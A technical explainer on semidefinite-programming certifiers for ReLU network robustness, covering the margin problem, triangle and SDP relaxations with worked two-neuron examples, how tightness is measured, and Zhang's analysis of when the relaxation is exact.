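# How improvements to semidefinite-programming certifiers for neural networks affect their tightness

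## Certifying a neural network and measuring how tight the certificate is

Neural network certification is the task of proving that a trained network gives the right answer on every input in some region. The network is usually an image classifier. Pixel changes too small for a person to notice can make such a classifier give a wrong label, and the altered image is called an adversarial example. Failing to find one does not prove that none exists, since a better search may find one later. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) notes that one set of attacks broke seven defences from a single 2018 conference. A certifier, or verifier, is a program that looks for a proof that the region contains no adversarial example.

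Some certifiers use semidefinite programming (SDP), a kind of optimization over matrices. They give stronger proofs than the common linear methods, but they run slowly and still fail to certify many inputs that are safe. Since 2018 researchers have changed them in several ways to certify more of these inputs. Judging those changes requires knowing what a certifier computes and how people tell a good bound from a poor one.

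### The margin problem

A ReLU network passes a list of numbers, such as pixel brightnesses, through a series of layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant (its bias) and applies the ReLU function, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A last linear step converts the final layer's values into one score per class. The network's answer is the class with the highest score.

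Two shapes of region are common. A per-pixel limit lets each pixel move by at most ε from its original value, which makes the region a box. With brightness scaled from 0 to 1, ε = 0.1 lets every pixel shift by a tenth of the full range. A Euclidean ball instead limits the square root of the summed squared changes to ε, so an attacker can make larger changes to a few pixels or smaller changes to many. For the same ε, the box reaches much further from the original image than the ball does. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, a corner of the box lies at a Euclidean distance of 28ε from the centre.

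The margin against a rival class is the score of the correct class minus the score of the rival. The margin problem is to find the smallest value of this difference over the region. If that value is positive for every rival, the input is safe. With ten classes, there are nine such problems per image. Many papers instead maximize the rival's score minus the correct class's score and look for a negative upper bound, which is equivalent.

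The problem is hard because each ReLU can be on (passing its value through) or off (returning zero), so n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ on/off patterns. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is linear and a linear program finds the smallest margin quickly. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, gave a proof that deciding such questions is NP-complete, and Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in it.

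The hardness half of the proof turns a 3SAT formula into a network. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one of three true-or-false conditions to hold, and the 3SAT problem is to decide whether some assignment satisfies every clause. The expression 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) equals 1 if any of its three 0-or-1 inputs is 1, and equals 0 otherwise. If the network adds up one such expression per clause, some input makes the total equal the number of clauses exactly when the formula has a solution. Extra neurons have to hold the inputs to 0 or 1, and the original proof had one of its gaps in this step. A method that always solved the network question quickly would therefore solve 3SAT quickly too, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, but can be solved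 in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

### Exact methods, and what a failed certificate means

Exact (or complete) methods solve the problem anyway and accept that the worst case may take exponential time. One route is mixed-integer programming, meaning linear programming in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each ReLU a switch a that is either 0 or 1. Suppose the value x entering the neuron lies between l and u; these limits are its pre-activation bounds. The output y then has to satisfy

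y ≥ x, y ≥ 0, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a).

With a = 1 the inequalities force y = x, and with a = 0 they force y = 0. A neuron is always on if its lower bound is above zero and always off if its upper bound is below zero. Such stable neurons need no switch, so tight pre-activation bounds make the search much shorter. When Tjeng and colleagues computed the bounds over all possible images instead of only the region around the image being tested, the average time per image on one MNIST network rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds. With all their refinements, they settled every test image for one MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1, finding an adversarial example for 4.38% of the images and proving robustness for the rest.

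Branch-and-bound, which mixed-integer solvers use internally, is a second route. The program first computes a quick lower bound on the margin. If the bound is not positive, the program picks a ReLU and creates two subproblems, one for each phase of the neuron, as *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) explains in its account of Reluplex. It discards every subproblem whose bound is positive and keeps splitting the others until none remains or it finds a real adversarial example. Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, replaced the linear-programming solver inside this loop with a much faster bounding method and reported speed-ups of up to a thousandfold. α,β-CROWN, a descendant of that tool, placed first among thirteen tools in the field's annual competition in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks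 Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). None of the teams lists semidefinite programming among its techniques.

With a time limit, a method called "exact" still leaves some inputs undecided, like any other method. Most of these proofs also concern an ideal network that computes with real numbers, while the deployed network rounds. Ladner and colleagues could decide borderline cases only by choosing a specific software version and numerical tolerance.

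Incomplete certifiers replace the margin problem with a relaxation, an easier problem that admits every real behaviour of the network and some impossible ones. The relaxation's minimum is never higher than the true minimum, so a positive value proves that the input is safe. A negative value could come from a real adversarial example or from a combination of neuron values that no input produces, and the bound alone does not show which. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) uses the term "false negatives" for safe inputs that a certifier fails to certify, and points out that a valid bound never certifies an unsafe input.

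Showing that an input is unsafe requires finding a misclassified input in the region around it. The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the image a small step in the direction that lowers the margin and projects it back into the region if it leaves.

### The triangle and its limits

The basic linear relaxation treats each ReLU separately. For a neuron with l < 0 < u, plot the output z against the incoming value x. The real function is a bent line running from (l, 0) through (0, 0) to (u, u). The relaxation admits the whole triangle with those three corners:

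z ≥ 0, z ≥ x, z ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the bent line. Letting the switch a in the mixed-integer version take any value between 0 and 1 gives the same triangle.

Raghunathan and colleagues show how this goes wrong with two neurons, z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Suppose both inputs range from −0.1 to 0.1, the rival class scores z₁ + z₂, and the correct class always scores 0.25. If both neurons are on, the rival scores 2x₁; if only one is on, it scores x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂. None of these can exceed 0.2, so the smallest margin is 0.05 and the input is safe.

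The value entering each neuron lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the triangle relaxation limits each output to at most half of (incoming value + 0.2). Adding the two limits gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + 0.2, which can be as large as 0.3. The bound on the margin is then −0.05, so the certificate fails. The relaxation reaches 0.3 at points such as x₁ = 0.1, x₂ = 0, where both neurons receive 0.1. A real ReLU would return 0.1, but the triangle allows both neurons to return 0.15 at once. The relaxation gap, the difference between the relaxation's optimum and the true one, is 0.1.

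Branch-and-bound fixes this by splitting the problem into three cases. When the first neuron is off, the rival's score is at most 0.2, so that case needs no further splitting. When it is on, the triangle relaxation of the second neuron still allows a total of 0.3, so the program must split that neuron too. The total is then at most 0.2 in both remaining cases.

Adding up two lines, as above, is a small example of bound propagation. Certifiers that use this method, such as CROWN, keep one straight line above each ReLU and one below. They start with the margin as a weighted sum of the last layer's values, replace each ReLU with whichever line gives a safe lower bound, and get a weighted sum of the previous layer's values. They repeat this back to the input. The minimum of the final sum over a box is its value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute weights (for a Euclidean ball,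 ε times the length of the weight vector). The line below may have any slope from 0 to 1, and versions of the method differ mainly in how they choose it. The method runs fast on graphics processors, but with the same pre-activation bounds it cannot give a tighter bound than a linear program that uses the full triangles.

Even the full triangle relaxation is not very tight. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 CPU-years to solve it to optimality, with separate linear programs for the neurons' pre-activation bounds, in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. The table gives some of their MNIST results for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Each figure is the percentage of test images that the network gets wrong or might get wrong under attack.

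| How they trained the network | ε | Errors PGD found | Errors the exact solver found | Not proved safe by the exact solver | Not proved safe by the best linear bound | Not proved safe by a fast linear bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.03 | 20.37 | 20.43 | 48.67 | 65.70 | 75.85 |
| On PGD examples | 0.1 | 15.86 | 16.25 | 34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
| Against a linear bound | 0.1 | 13.39 | 14.45 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |

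For the network trained on PGD examples, that computation reduced the unproved share of test images from 71% to 62%, while the exact solver reduced it to 34%, even with a one-hour limit. At least 27% of the test images were therefore safe, but no triangle-based certifier could prove it. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes this limit with stronger inequalities for individual neurons, while semidefinite relaxations overcome it by treating the neurons jointly.

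### What a semidefinite program is

A linear program minimizes a weighted sum of unknown numbers under linear equations and inequalities. In a semidefinite program, the unknowns are the entries of a symmetric matrix X. The objective and the other constraints are still linear in those entries, but X must also be positive semidefinite, written X ⪰ 0. This means that vᵀXv ≥ 0 for every vector v, or equivalently that X has no negative eigenvalues. The standard form is to minimize ⟨C, X⟩ subject to ⟨Aₖ, X⟩ = bₖ for each k and X ⪰ 0, where ⟨C, X⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. If X must be diagonal, it is positive semidefinite exactly when its diagonal entries are non-negative, so the problem becomes a linear program.

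The extra condition limits which values the entries can take together. In a 3 × 3 matrix with ones on the diagonal, each off-diagonal entry taken alone could be anything from −1 to 1. But if the entry linking items 1 and 2 and the entry linking items 2 and 3 are both 0.9, the entry linking items 1 and 3 must be at least 0.62. If the entries are correlations, this means that two variables that both correlate strongly with a third must also correlate with each other. In an SDP certifier, the entries stand for neuron values and their pairwise products, so the condition can rule out pairs of outputs that two separate triangles would allow.

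The drawback is the size of the matrix. Interior-point methods, the standard accurate solvers, have to store and factorize large and often dense matrices. First-order methods need less computation per step and can handle bigger problems, but they are less accurate. A certifier does not need the exact optimum, though. Every semidefinite minimization has a dual, a companion maximization problem, and any point that satisfies the dual's constraints gives a valid lower bound on the minimum. Stopping at such a point before reaching the optimum still gives a proof, but of a weaker bound.

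### How to measure tightness

The most direct test compares the certifier's bound with the true smallest margin, computed by an exact method. This is feasible only on small networks, and even there a time limit can mean that the exact method returns only a range for the margin, as in the first two rows of the table. The difference between the bound and the true margin is the sum of the relaxation gap and the solver error, which is the extra looseness from not solving the relaxation fully. Unless the solver also proves that it reached the relaxation's optimum, it is unclear which of the two causes the difference.

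On larger networks, researchers compare certified accuracy with the accuracy that survives an attack. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the certifier proves safe at a stated ε. (Some papers count only correctly classified inputs in the denominator, which raises the figure.) The true robust accuracy lies between the two numbers, so a narrow gap is good evidence that the certifier is tight. A wide gap could mean a loose certifier or a weak attack. On an MNIST network with a single hidden layer, for example, Salman and colleagues found errors on 11.51% of the images with PGD and on 14.36% with the exact solver, so PGD missed errors on almost 3% of the images.

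Solver error can badly distort this measure. Maleki and Adibi report an MNIST experiment in which a linear certifier proved 14% of the inputs safe, an SDP certifier 22%, and the two in sequence 36%, with an attack-based upper bound of 48%. They expected the SDP certifier alone to match the combination, and explain that its solver failed to converge on some inputs. Because 14% and 22% add up to exactly 36%, the SDP certifier would have proved none of the inputs that the linear one did, which looks much more like solver failure than a loose relaxation.

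The tightness of a certificate depends as much on the network as on the certifier. In the last row of the table, the best linear bound comes within three points of the exact answer because training had produced a network that suits linear bounds. A paper that trains a new network for its own certifier, or retrains an old one because the original weights are missing, changes both the network and the certifier.

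The easiest comparison is between two relaxations on the same inputs. It needs no exact answer, and it shows which bound is tighter but not how far either is from the truth. In the table's second row, for example, the two linear bounds differ by ten points, but that difference does not measure the 27 points that remain. Both relaxations should also start from the same pre-activation bounds. In the two-neuron example, widening these bounds from ±0.2 to ±0.3 moves the triangle relaxation's bound on the margin from −0.05 to −0.15, although the relaxation is the same. Raghunathan and colleagues gave the linear and semidefinite certifiers identical bounds on their deepest network, but they computed those bounds with simple interval arithmetic, so their comparison does not show how a linear certifier with better bounds would have done.

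Slow certifiers limit how many images can be tested, which makes sample size a real concern. Salman and colleagues searched for the largest provable ε on only ten images per dataset. With 100 images and a certified accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. Running two certifiers on the same images helps a good deal, because one can count the images on which they disagree.

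## The 2018 semidefinite relaxation and its first measurements

The triangle relaxation fails on the two-neuron example because it lets both neurons output more at once than any real input could make them. The relaxation that Raghunathan and colleagues published in 2018 puts all the neurons into one matrix, so a high output from one neuron can limit another's output. It solves the margin problem in its reversed form, so the goal is a negative upper bound. Later SDP certifiers mostly modify this relaxation or solve it faster.

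### From the ReLU to the lifted matrix

A neuron with incoming value x and output z = max(x, 0) satisfies three conditions:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ x, z(z − x) = 0.

The third constraint makes z equal to either 0 or x, and the first two ensure that it is the larger of these. Together the three are equivalent to the ReLU, so the formulation is still exact. The limits l ≤ x ≤ u on an input can also be written as a quadratic constraint, (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0, which rearranges to x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu.

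The only non-linear terms left are the products x², xz and z². The next step, lifting, gives each product a variable of its own. Put the numbers 1, x and z into a vector v and form the lifted matrix P = vvᵀ, which contains all their pairwise products. Its rows are (1, x, z), (x, X, Y) and (z, Y, Z), where X stands for x², Y for xz and Z for z². The conditions are now linear in the entries of P:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ x, Z = Y, X ≤ (l + u)x − lu.

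A matrix of the form vvᵀ is positive semidefinite and has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the first. Conversely, a positive semidefinite matrix of rank one with a 1 in its top left corner must have X = x², Y = xz and Z = z², so it describes values the neuron can actually take. But the set of rank-one matrices is not convex, since the average of two of them usually has rank two. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore drop the rank condition and keep only P ⪰ 0, which leaves a semidefinite program.

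The relaxation gap comes from this step. Positive semidefiniteness forces X to be at least x², but it does not stop X from being larger. Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio (2022), in *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations*, trace the looseness of the relaxation to this missing upper limit on the product entries. The input limits supply part of it, because they imply

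X − x² ≤ (x − l)(u − x).

The excess must be zero when x sits at either end of its range, and it can be largest in the middle.

For a whole layer, v holds the number 1, all the inputs and all the neurons' outputs. If a neuron's incoming value is a weighted sum of the inputs x₁, x₂, …, that sum replaces x in the conditions. The condition Z = Y then sets the entry for z² equal to the same weighted sum of the entries for x₁z, x₂z, ….

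### The vector picture

A matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when its entries are the dot products of some set of vectors. For one neuron, P ⪰ 0 means that there are vectors e, p and q with e·e = 1, x = p·e, z = q·e, X = p·p, Y = p·q and Z = q·q. So x and z are the lengths of the projections of p and q onto the unit vector e, with a minus sign if the projection points opposite to e.

The condition Z = Y becomes q·q = p·q, so q is perpendicular to q − p. By the theorem that an angle in a semicircle is a right angle, q lies on the sphere that has p as a diameter. The centre of this sphere is p/2 and its radius is half the length of p. The point of the sphere that reaches furthest in the direction of e gives the largest output:

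z ≤ (x + ‖p‖)/2.

If p lies along e, its length is |x| and the bound equals the ReLU of x. If p turns away from e while x stays fixed, p must get longer, which loosens the bound. For example, if x = 1 and p is at 60 degrees to e, p has length 2 and the neuron's output can be as high as 1.5 instead of 1. The earlier excess, X − x², is the squared length of the part of p perpendicular to e, so tight input limits keep p close to e.

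In *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, Zhang (2020) describes the rank-one condition geometrically, as holding when all the vectors lie on one line. He proves for a related problem that the relaxation is exact for one hidden layer under certain conditions, and explains why it is usually loose for several layers.

### The two-neuron example worked through

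Suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ each range from −a to a, and we want to maximize z₁ + z₂, where z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

This is the earlier example with a in place of 0.1, so the true maximum is 2a.

The triangle relaxation limits each output to half of (incoming value + 2a), which lets the total reach 3a.

For the SDP, let p₁ and p₂ be the vectors for the two inputs. With l = −a and u = a, the input constraint is just X ≤ a², so neither vector can be longer than a. The incoming vectors of the two neurons are p₁ + p₂ and p₁ − p₂. Applying the bound from the vector picture to each neuron and adding gives

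z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + (‖p₁ + p₂‖ + ‖p₁ − p₂‖)/2.

The parallelogram law ties the two lengths together:

‖p₁ + p₂‖² + ‖p₁ − p₂‖² = 2‖p₁‖² + 2‖p₂‖² ≤ 4a².

Two lengths with a fixed sum of squares have the largest total when they are equal, which here means √2·a each. Since x₁ ≤ a, the SDP's bound is (1 + √2)a, or about 2.41a.

The bound is the SDP's optimum because the SDP attains it when p₁ has length a and points along e, and p₂ has length a and is perpendicular to e. Each neuron then has input value a, represented by a vector of length √2·a, and outputs about 1.21a. The matrix entry for x₂ is 0, while the entry for x₂² is a². No real number can match both entries, and the solution also violates an inequality between the two neurons that every real input satisfies, but the relaxation does not exclude it.

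With a = 0.1 and the correct class's score at 0.25, as before, the SDP limits the rival's score to about 0.241. The margin is at least 0.0086, so the SDP certifies the input that the triangle relaxation could not.

Raghunathan and colleagues also plot which pairs of outputs each relaxation allows when the input is fixed at x₁ = x₂ = a/2. The triangles allow any z₁ up to 1.5a together with any z₂ up to a. In the SDP, z₁ can reach 1.5a only if p₁ and p₂ are the same vector, which makes p₁ − p₂ zero and therefore z₂ zero. When z₂ is at its maximum, about 0.87a, the parts of p₁ and p₂ perpendicular to e cancel in p₁ + p₂, so z₁ is at its true value, a. The largest possible z₁ + z₂ is 2.5a for the triangles and about 1.91a for the SDP, while the real network gives a.

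### Why the triangle is tighter for a single ReLU

The SDP's advantage comes entirely from this coupling. For one neuron with incoming value between l and u, substituting the longest allowed p into the bound gives

z ≤ (x + √((l + u)x − lu))/2.

At x = l and at x = u this equals the true output. In between, the curve bulges upwards, so it never runs below the top edge of the triangle, which is the straight line between the same two points. The curve and the line coincide if the range is symmetric around zero. This is the case for both neurons in the example, so the SDP is no looser than the triangle on each neuron taken alone.

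The SDP relaxation can be looser than the triangle relaxation when a neuron's input range is not symmetric about zero. Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues (2021) plot the case l = −4, u = 1 in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts*. At x = 0 the real output is 0, the triangle allows 0.8 and the SDP allows 1. The SDP compares even less well on stable neurons, for which the triangle relaxation is exact and the SDP is not. If l = −4 and u = 0, the neuron always outputs 0, but the SDP allows an output of 0.5 at x = −1.

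This can outweigh the coupling in practice. Batten and colleagues trained a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, without any defence against adversarial examples. At ε = 0.03, 0.035 and 0.04, the 2018 SDP proved fewer images safe than the plain linear relaxation, and took longer. The 2018 relaxation is therefore not always tighter than the triangles, although the 2018 tests could give that impression.

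### Random weights

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for wide layers with random weights, the SDP bound is tighter than the linear bound by a factor that grows with the layer's size. Their theorem concerns one hidden layer of m neurons with d inputs, each between −1 and 1, and no biases. Every weight is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the objective is the sum of all the outputs. The linear bound is at least md/2. With probability at least 1 − exp(−(d + m)), the SDP bound is at most a constant times m√d + d√m. If m = d, the ratio of the linear bound to the SDP bound grows like the square root of d.

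The linear half of the proof uses the centre of the box, where every neuron's input is 0. Across the box, each input can range from −d to d, so the triangle relaxation allows each neuron to output d/2 at the centre. Summing over the m neurons gives md/2.

In the SDP, each of the d input vectors has length at most 1, so their squared lengths sum to at most d. Because q·q = p·q, a neuron's output vector q is never longer than its incoming vector p. The squared lengths of the output vectors therefore sum to at most d times the square of the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector. For random signs, that factor is at most √m + √d, up to a constant. A sum of m numbers is at most √m times the square root of their summed squares, so the total output is at most about √m·√d·(√m + √d) = m√d + d√m.

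The true maximum grows at the same rate as the SDP bound, so the bound is within a constant factor of it here. A random corner of the box gives a total of about 0.4·m√d. Choosing each input's sign to match the sum of its outgoing weights gives at least about 0.8·d√m.

The theorem applies to random weights rather than trained ones, and it leaves the constant unspecified. It shows that the triangles can be very loose on wide layers, but it does not predict the difference on any particular trained network.

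### Several layers, and where pre-activation bounds enter

A deeper network needs no new idea. The vector v now holds the number 1, the input and the outputs of every hidden layer, and each layer's outputs play the part of inputs to the next. Raghunathan and colleagues leave the biases out of their formulas but include them in their tests; *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) writes them out. Let P[·] denote the entry of P that stands for a given value or product. For a neuron with output z, bias b, and weights wₖ on the previous layer's values xₖ, the constraints are

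P[z] ≥ 0, P[z] ≥ Σ wₖP[xₖ] + b,

P[z²] = Σ wₖP[xₖz] + bP[z],

P[xₖ²] ≤ (lₖ + uₖ)P[xₖ] − lₖuₖ,

together with P[1] = 1 and P ⪰ 0 for the whole matrix.

In the last inequality, lₖ and uₖ are limits on a neuron's output, which follow from its pre-activation bounds. The certifier must compute them before building the SDP. The 2018 paper uses interval arithmetic, which finds the upper limit of a weighted sum by multiplying each positive weight by its input's upper limit and each negative weight by its input's lower limit, then adding the products. This is fast, but it ignores how the inputs of a deeper layer depend on one another.

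Suppose a third neuron in the example computes y = ReLU(z₁ + z₂). Since z₁ and z₂ can each reach 2a, interval arithmetic gives y an upper limit of 4a, twice the true limit. Suppose y then feeds a fourth neuron, ReLU(y − a), which should return 0 when y = a. At that point, the excess of P[y²] over the square of y can be as large as (y − l)(u − y), which is 3a² with the limit 4a and a² with the limit 2a. In the relaxation, a neuron that receives the value 0 can return up to half the length of its incoming vector, whose squared length here equals the excess. By itself, the bound on the excess therefore allows an output of up to 0.87a with the limit 4a and 0.5a with the limit 2a.

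The SDP has a finite optimum even without these inequalities at the hidden layers, because an output vector is never longer than its incoming vector. But Raghunathan and colleagues report that the certificates were useless without them, as more than 90% of the test images were not certified.

### The 2018 tests

Raghunathan and colleagues tested the relaxation on three fully connected MNIST networks, none of them trained to suit it. Two have a single hidden layer of 500 neurons. One of these was trained with an earlier defence that penalizes a bound on the network's gradient, and the other with Wong and Kolter's method, which trains against a linear relaxation. The third has hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons, and its training included adversarial examples that PGD found at ε = 0.3. All the tests used a per-pixel limit of ε = 0.1 and the same 1,000 random test images. The table gives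 percentages of these images.

| How they trained the network | Errors PGD found | Not certified by the SDP | Not certified by the linear relaxation | Not certified by the gradient bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a gradient penalty | 15 | 20 | 97 | 35 |
| Against a linear relaxation | 18 | 20 | 22 | 93 |
| On PGD examples | 9 | 18 | 100 | not applicable |

The SDP gave the best certificate on every network, including the two trained for another certifier. The linear and gradient bounds each worked well only on the network trained for that kind of bound. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the linear relaxation's 97% to the number of unstable neurons. On a typical image, 75% of the hidden neurons in the gradient-penalized network can switch between on and off within the region, compared with 20% in the network trained against a linear relaxation. The triangle relaxation is exact for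 neurons that cannot switch. They also quote a result from Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer method, which left 30% of the images uncertified on the gradient-penalized network, ten points more than the SDP.

On the PGD-trained network, the SDP bound and the PGD attack result differ by nine percentage points. Raghunathan and colleagues measured how close PGD came to changing the network's classification of each image. The average margin after the attack was 4.5 on certified images and 1.2 on uncertified ones, and they suggested that a stronger attack might cause the network to misclassify many of the uncertified images. But a loose bound would produce the same pattern, since it fails first on the images with the smallest margins.

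The SDP took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, while the linear program took about 5 minutes. Later measurements of the same SDP were longer. Batten and colleagues reported average times from 41 minutes to almost five hours, using three images per network. Lan and colleagues used five images and reported averages from 3.4 to 14 hours. The teams used different computers and different software to set up the problem, so the 25-minute figure is a rough guide at best.

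### How the results have aged

Newer SDP certifiers have improved on the 2018 figures for the same three networks at the same ε. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) uses a different solver and tighter pre-activation bounds from CROWN, but its relaxation has the same optimum as the 2018 one when both start from the same bounds. The certifiers of Batten and colleagues and of Lan and colleagues also add constraints. Each cell in the next table gives the certified accuracy, then the accuracy under PGD, both in per cent.

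| How they trained the network | Raghunathan and colleagues, 1,000 images | Dathathri and colleagues, 500 images | Batten and colleagues, 100 images | Lan and colleagues, 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a gradient penalty | 80 / 85 | 85.2 / 86.4 | 84 / 84 | 84 / 84 |
| Against a linear relaxation | 80 / 82 | 80.2 / 81.2 | 80 / 80 | 80 / 80 |
| On PGD examples | 82 / 91 | 91.0 / 93.4 | 91 / 94 | 94 / 94 |

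On the PGD-trained network, the gap shrank from nine points in 2018 to 2.4 points by 2020, and it disappeared on Lan and colleagues' 100 images. Most of the images in the 2018 gap were therefore probably safe, but the certifier could not prove it.

Dathathri and colleagues credit the CROWN bounds with almost closing the gap on all three networks. This makes sense for the PGD-trained network, where the bounds from interval arithmetic get looser from layer to layer. Lan and colleagues tested this more cleanly on that network. Their certifier proved 88% of the images safe with interval arithmetic and 94% with a tighter method that carries symbolic formulas through the layers.

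The explanation does not work for the gradient-penalized network, which has a single hidden layer. Interval arithmetic already gives the exact pre-activation bounds for that layer, so CROWN cannot improve on them. Yet the linear relaxation also went from certifying 3% of the images on this network in 2018 to 39.5% in 2020. A smaller input region may be the cause. The 2018 formula lets each pixel vary by ε in either direction, even if its value falls below 0 or rises above 1. Restricting pixels to values between 0 and 1 nearly halves the range of every black pixel, and most pixels in an MNIST image are black.

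The 2018 comparison also made the linear relaxation look weaker than it is. On the PGD-trained network, it certified 0% in 2018, 26.6% in tests by Dathathri and colleagues, and 65% in tests by Batten and colleagues, who computed the pre-activation bounds symbolically. Both teams' SDP certifiers reached 91%, so the 65% result leaves a gap of about 26 points, compared with 82 in 2018.

The solver also limited the 2018 method to small networks. The lifted matrix has 1,285 rows for the networks with one hidden layer and 1,135 for the PGD-trained network. An interior-point solver's memory use grows with the fourth power of the number of neurons, and Dathathri and colleagues estimate that 10,000 neurons would take about 10 petabytes. Faster solvers have since raised the limit, but Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*,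 still describe SDP relaxations as too computationally demanding for networks with more than about 10,000 neurons. Using the same SDP to compute the pre-activation bounds, which they call critical for deep networks, also takes too much computation.

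## Why the relaxation is exact for one layer and loose for several

In the 2018 tests, the SDP bound came within five percentage points of PGD on the networks with one hidden layer and within nine on the network with three. Better pre-activation bounds later closed most of the gap on the deeper network, but Zhang argues that depth itself also loosens the relaxation. His argument concerns a modified attack problem whose relaxation has a solution that can be drawn geometrically.

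### The target problem

An attacker who wants the smallest successful change looks for the input closest to the original x̂ at which the margin is zero or negative. Zhang replaces the condition on the margin with a condition on f(x), the outputs of the last hidden layer. They must lie within a radius ρ of a chosen target ẑ:

minimize ‖x − x̂‖ subject to ‖f(x) − ẑ‖ ≤ ρ.

All distances are Euclidean. Because the SDP is a relaxation, the distance it returns is either correct or too short.

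Zhang calls the relaxation tight only if it has a unique solution and that solution has rank one. The solution matrix then gives both the nearest input and its distance. If higher-rank solutions are optimal along with the rank-one solution, the distance is still correct, but an interior-point solver converges to a higher-rank solution, which does not reveal the nearest input. Checking that the input vectors lie on the line through e is enough to establish rank one, because the ReLU constraints then force the output vectors onto the same line.

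### From one neuron to a hyperbola

For a single neuron, z = ReLU(x), with input vector p and output vector q, the relaxation finds the p closest to x̂e for which q can be within ρ of ẑe.

For a given p, the vector q can lie anywhere in the ball that has p as a diameter, provided that q·e is at least 0 and at least p·e. (Zhang relaxes the condition q·q = p·q to q·q ≤ p·q, which fills in the sphere of the 2018 picture.) If the target lies beyond the ball, the closest q is at distance ‖ẑe − p/2‖ − ‖p‖/2. Requiring this to be at most ρ, and doubling both sides, gives

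‖p − 2ẑe‖ − ‖p‖ ≤ 2ρ.

The points whose distances from the two foci, 0 and 2ẑe, differ by 2ρ form a hyperbola. The inequality excludes everything inside the branch that curves around the origin. If ẑ is larger than ρ, the tip of this branch lies at ẑ − ρ on the line through e, the hyperbola's major axis. A real input has to rise to ẑ − ρ to bring the output close enough, so the tip is the true answer. The relaxation instead returns the point on the branch nearest to x̂e, even if that point is not the tip.

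For a start close to the tip, the nearest point is the tip itself. From further back, the sides of the curve are closer. The change comes when the distance to the tip reaches the tip's radius of curvature, (ẑ² − ρ²)/ρ, so the relaxation is exact as long as

ẑ − x̂ < ẑ²/ρ.

Zhang's one-neuron theorem also covers the remaining cases. For a target ẑ, start x̂ and radius ρ, the relaxation is exact if and only if ρ ≥ |ẑ| or ρ < ẑ/(1 − min{0, x̂/ẑ}). When the target is positive, the relaxation is therefore exact at every radius if x̂ ≥ 0, but if x̂ < 0 it is not exact for ẑ²/(ẑ + |x̂|) ≤ ρ < ẑ.

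### Starting at −1 with a target of 1

For x̂ = −1 and ẑ = 1, the bad band runs from 0.5 to 1.

At ρ = 0.4, the output must be at least 0.6, so the input must rise from −1 to 0.6, a true distance of 1.6. The tip's radius of curvature is (1 − 0.16)/0.4 = 2.1, which is more than 1.6, so the tip is the nearest point and the SDP also gives 1.6.

At ρ = 0.75, the input only has to reach 0.25, and the true distance is 1.25. The radius of curvature is now 0.58, so the nearest point lies off the axis. Write p as (u, v), with u measured along e and v perpendicular to it. The hyperbola is

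(u − 1)²/0.5625 − v²/0.4375 = 1,

and the squared distance from the start is (u + 1)² + v². Substituting v² from the first equation into the second leaves a quadratic in u with its minimum at u = −0.125. Then v² = 0.546875, and the squared distance is 0.765625 + 0.546875 = 1.3125. The SDP's answer is the square root of that, about 1.15.

In this solution the neuron's input is −0.125 and its output is about 0.29, where a real ReLU would output 0. The matrix entry for x² is 0.5625, although the square of −0.125 is only about 0.016.

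The same calculation for any radius ρ in the band gives an SDP distance of √(3(1 − ρ²)), while the true distance is 2 − ρ. At ρ = 0.99, the true distance is 1.01 and the SDP distance is 0.24. At ρ = 1, both drop to zero because the starting input already produces an output within the radius.

### One hidden layer

With a whole layer, z = ReLU(Wx), every neuron contributes its own hyperbolic constraint, and the relaxation projects the input vectors onto the region where all the constraints hold. Zhang has no complete answer here, only sufficient conditions. The relaxation is exact if the start already meets the target, ρ ≥ ‖ReLU(Wx̂) − ẑ‖, or if both of these hold:

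ρ < ẑ_min/(2(1 + κ)),

the largest entry of |Wx̂ − ẑ| is below ẑ_min²/(2ρκ).

Here ẑ_min is the smallest target output, and κ = ‖W‖²·‖(WWᵀ)⁻¹‖∞. The norm ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector, and ‖(WWᵀ)⁻¹‖∞ is the largest sum of absolute values in any row of (WWᵀ)⁻¹.

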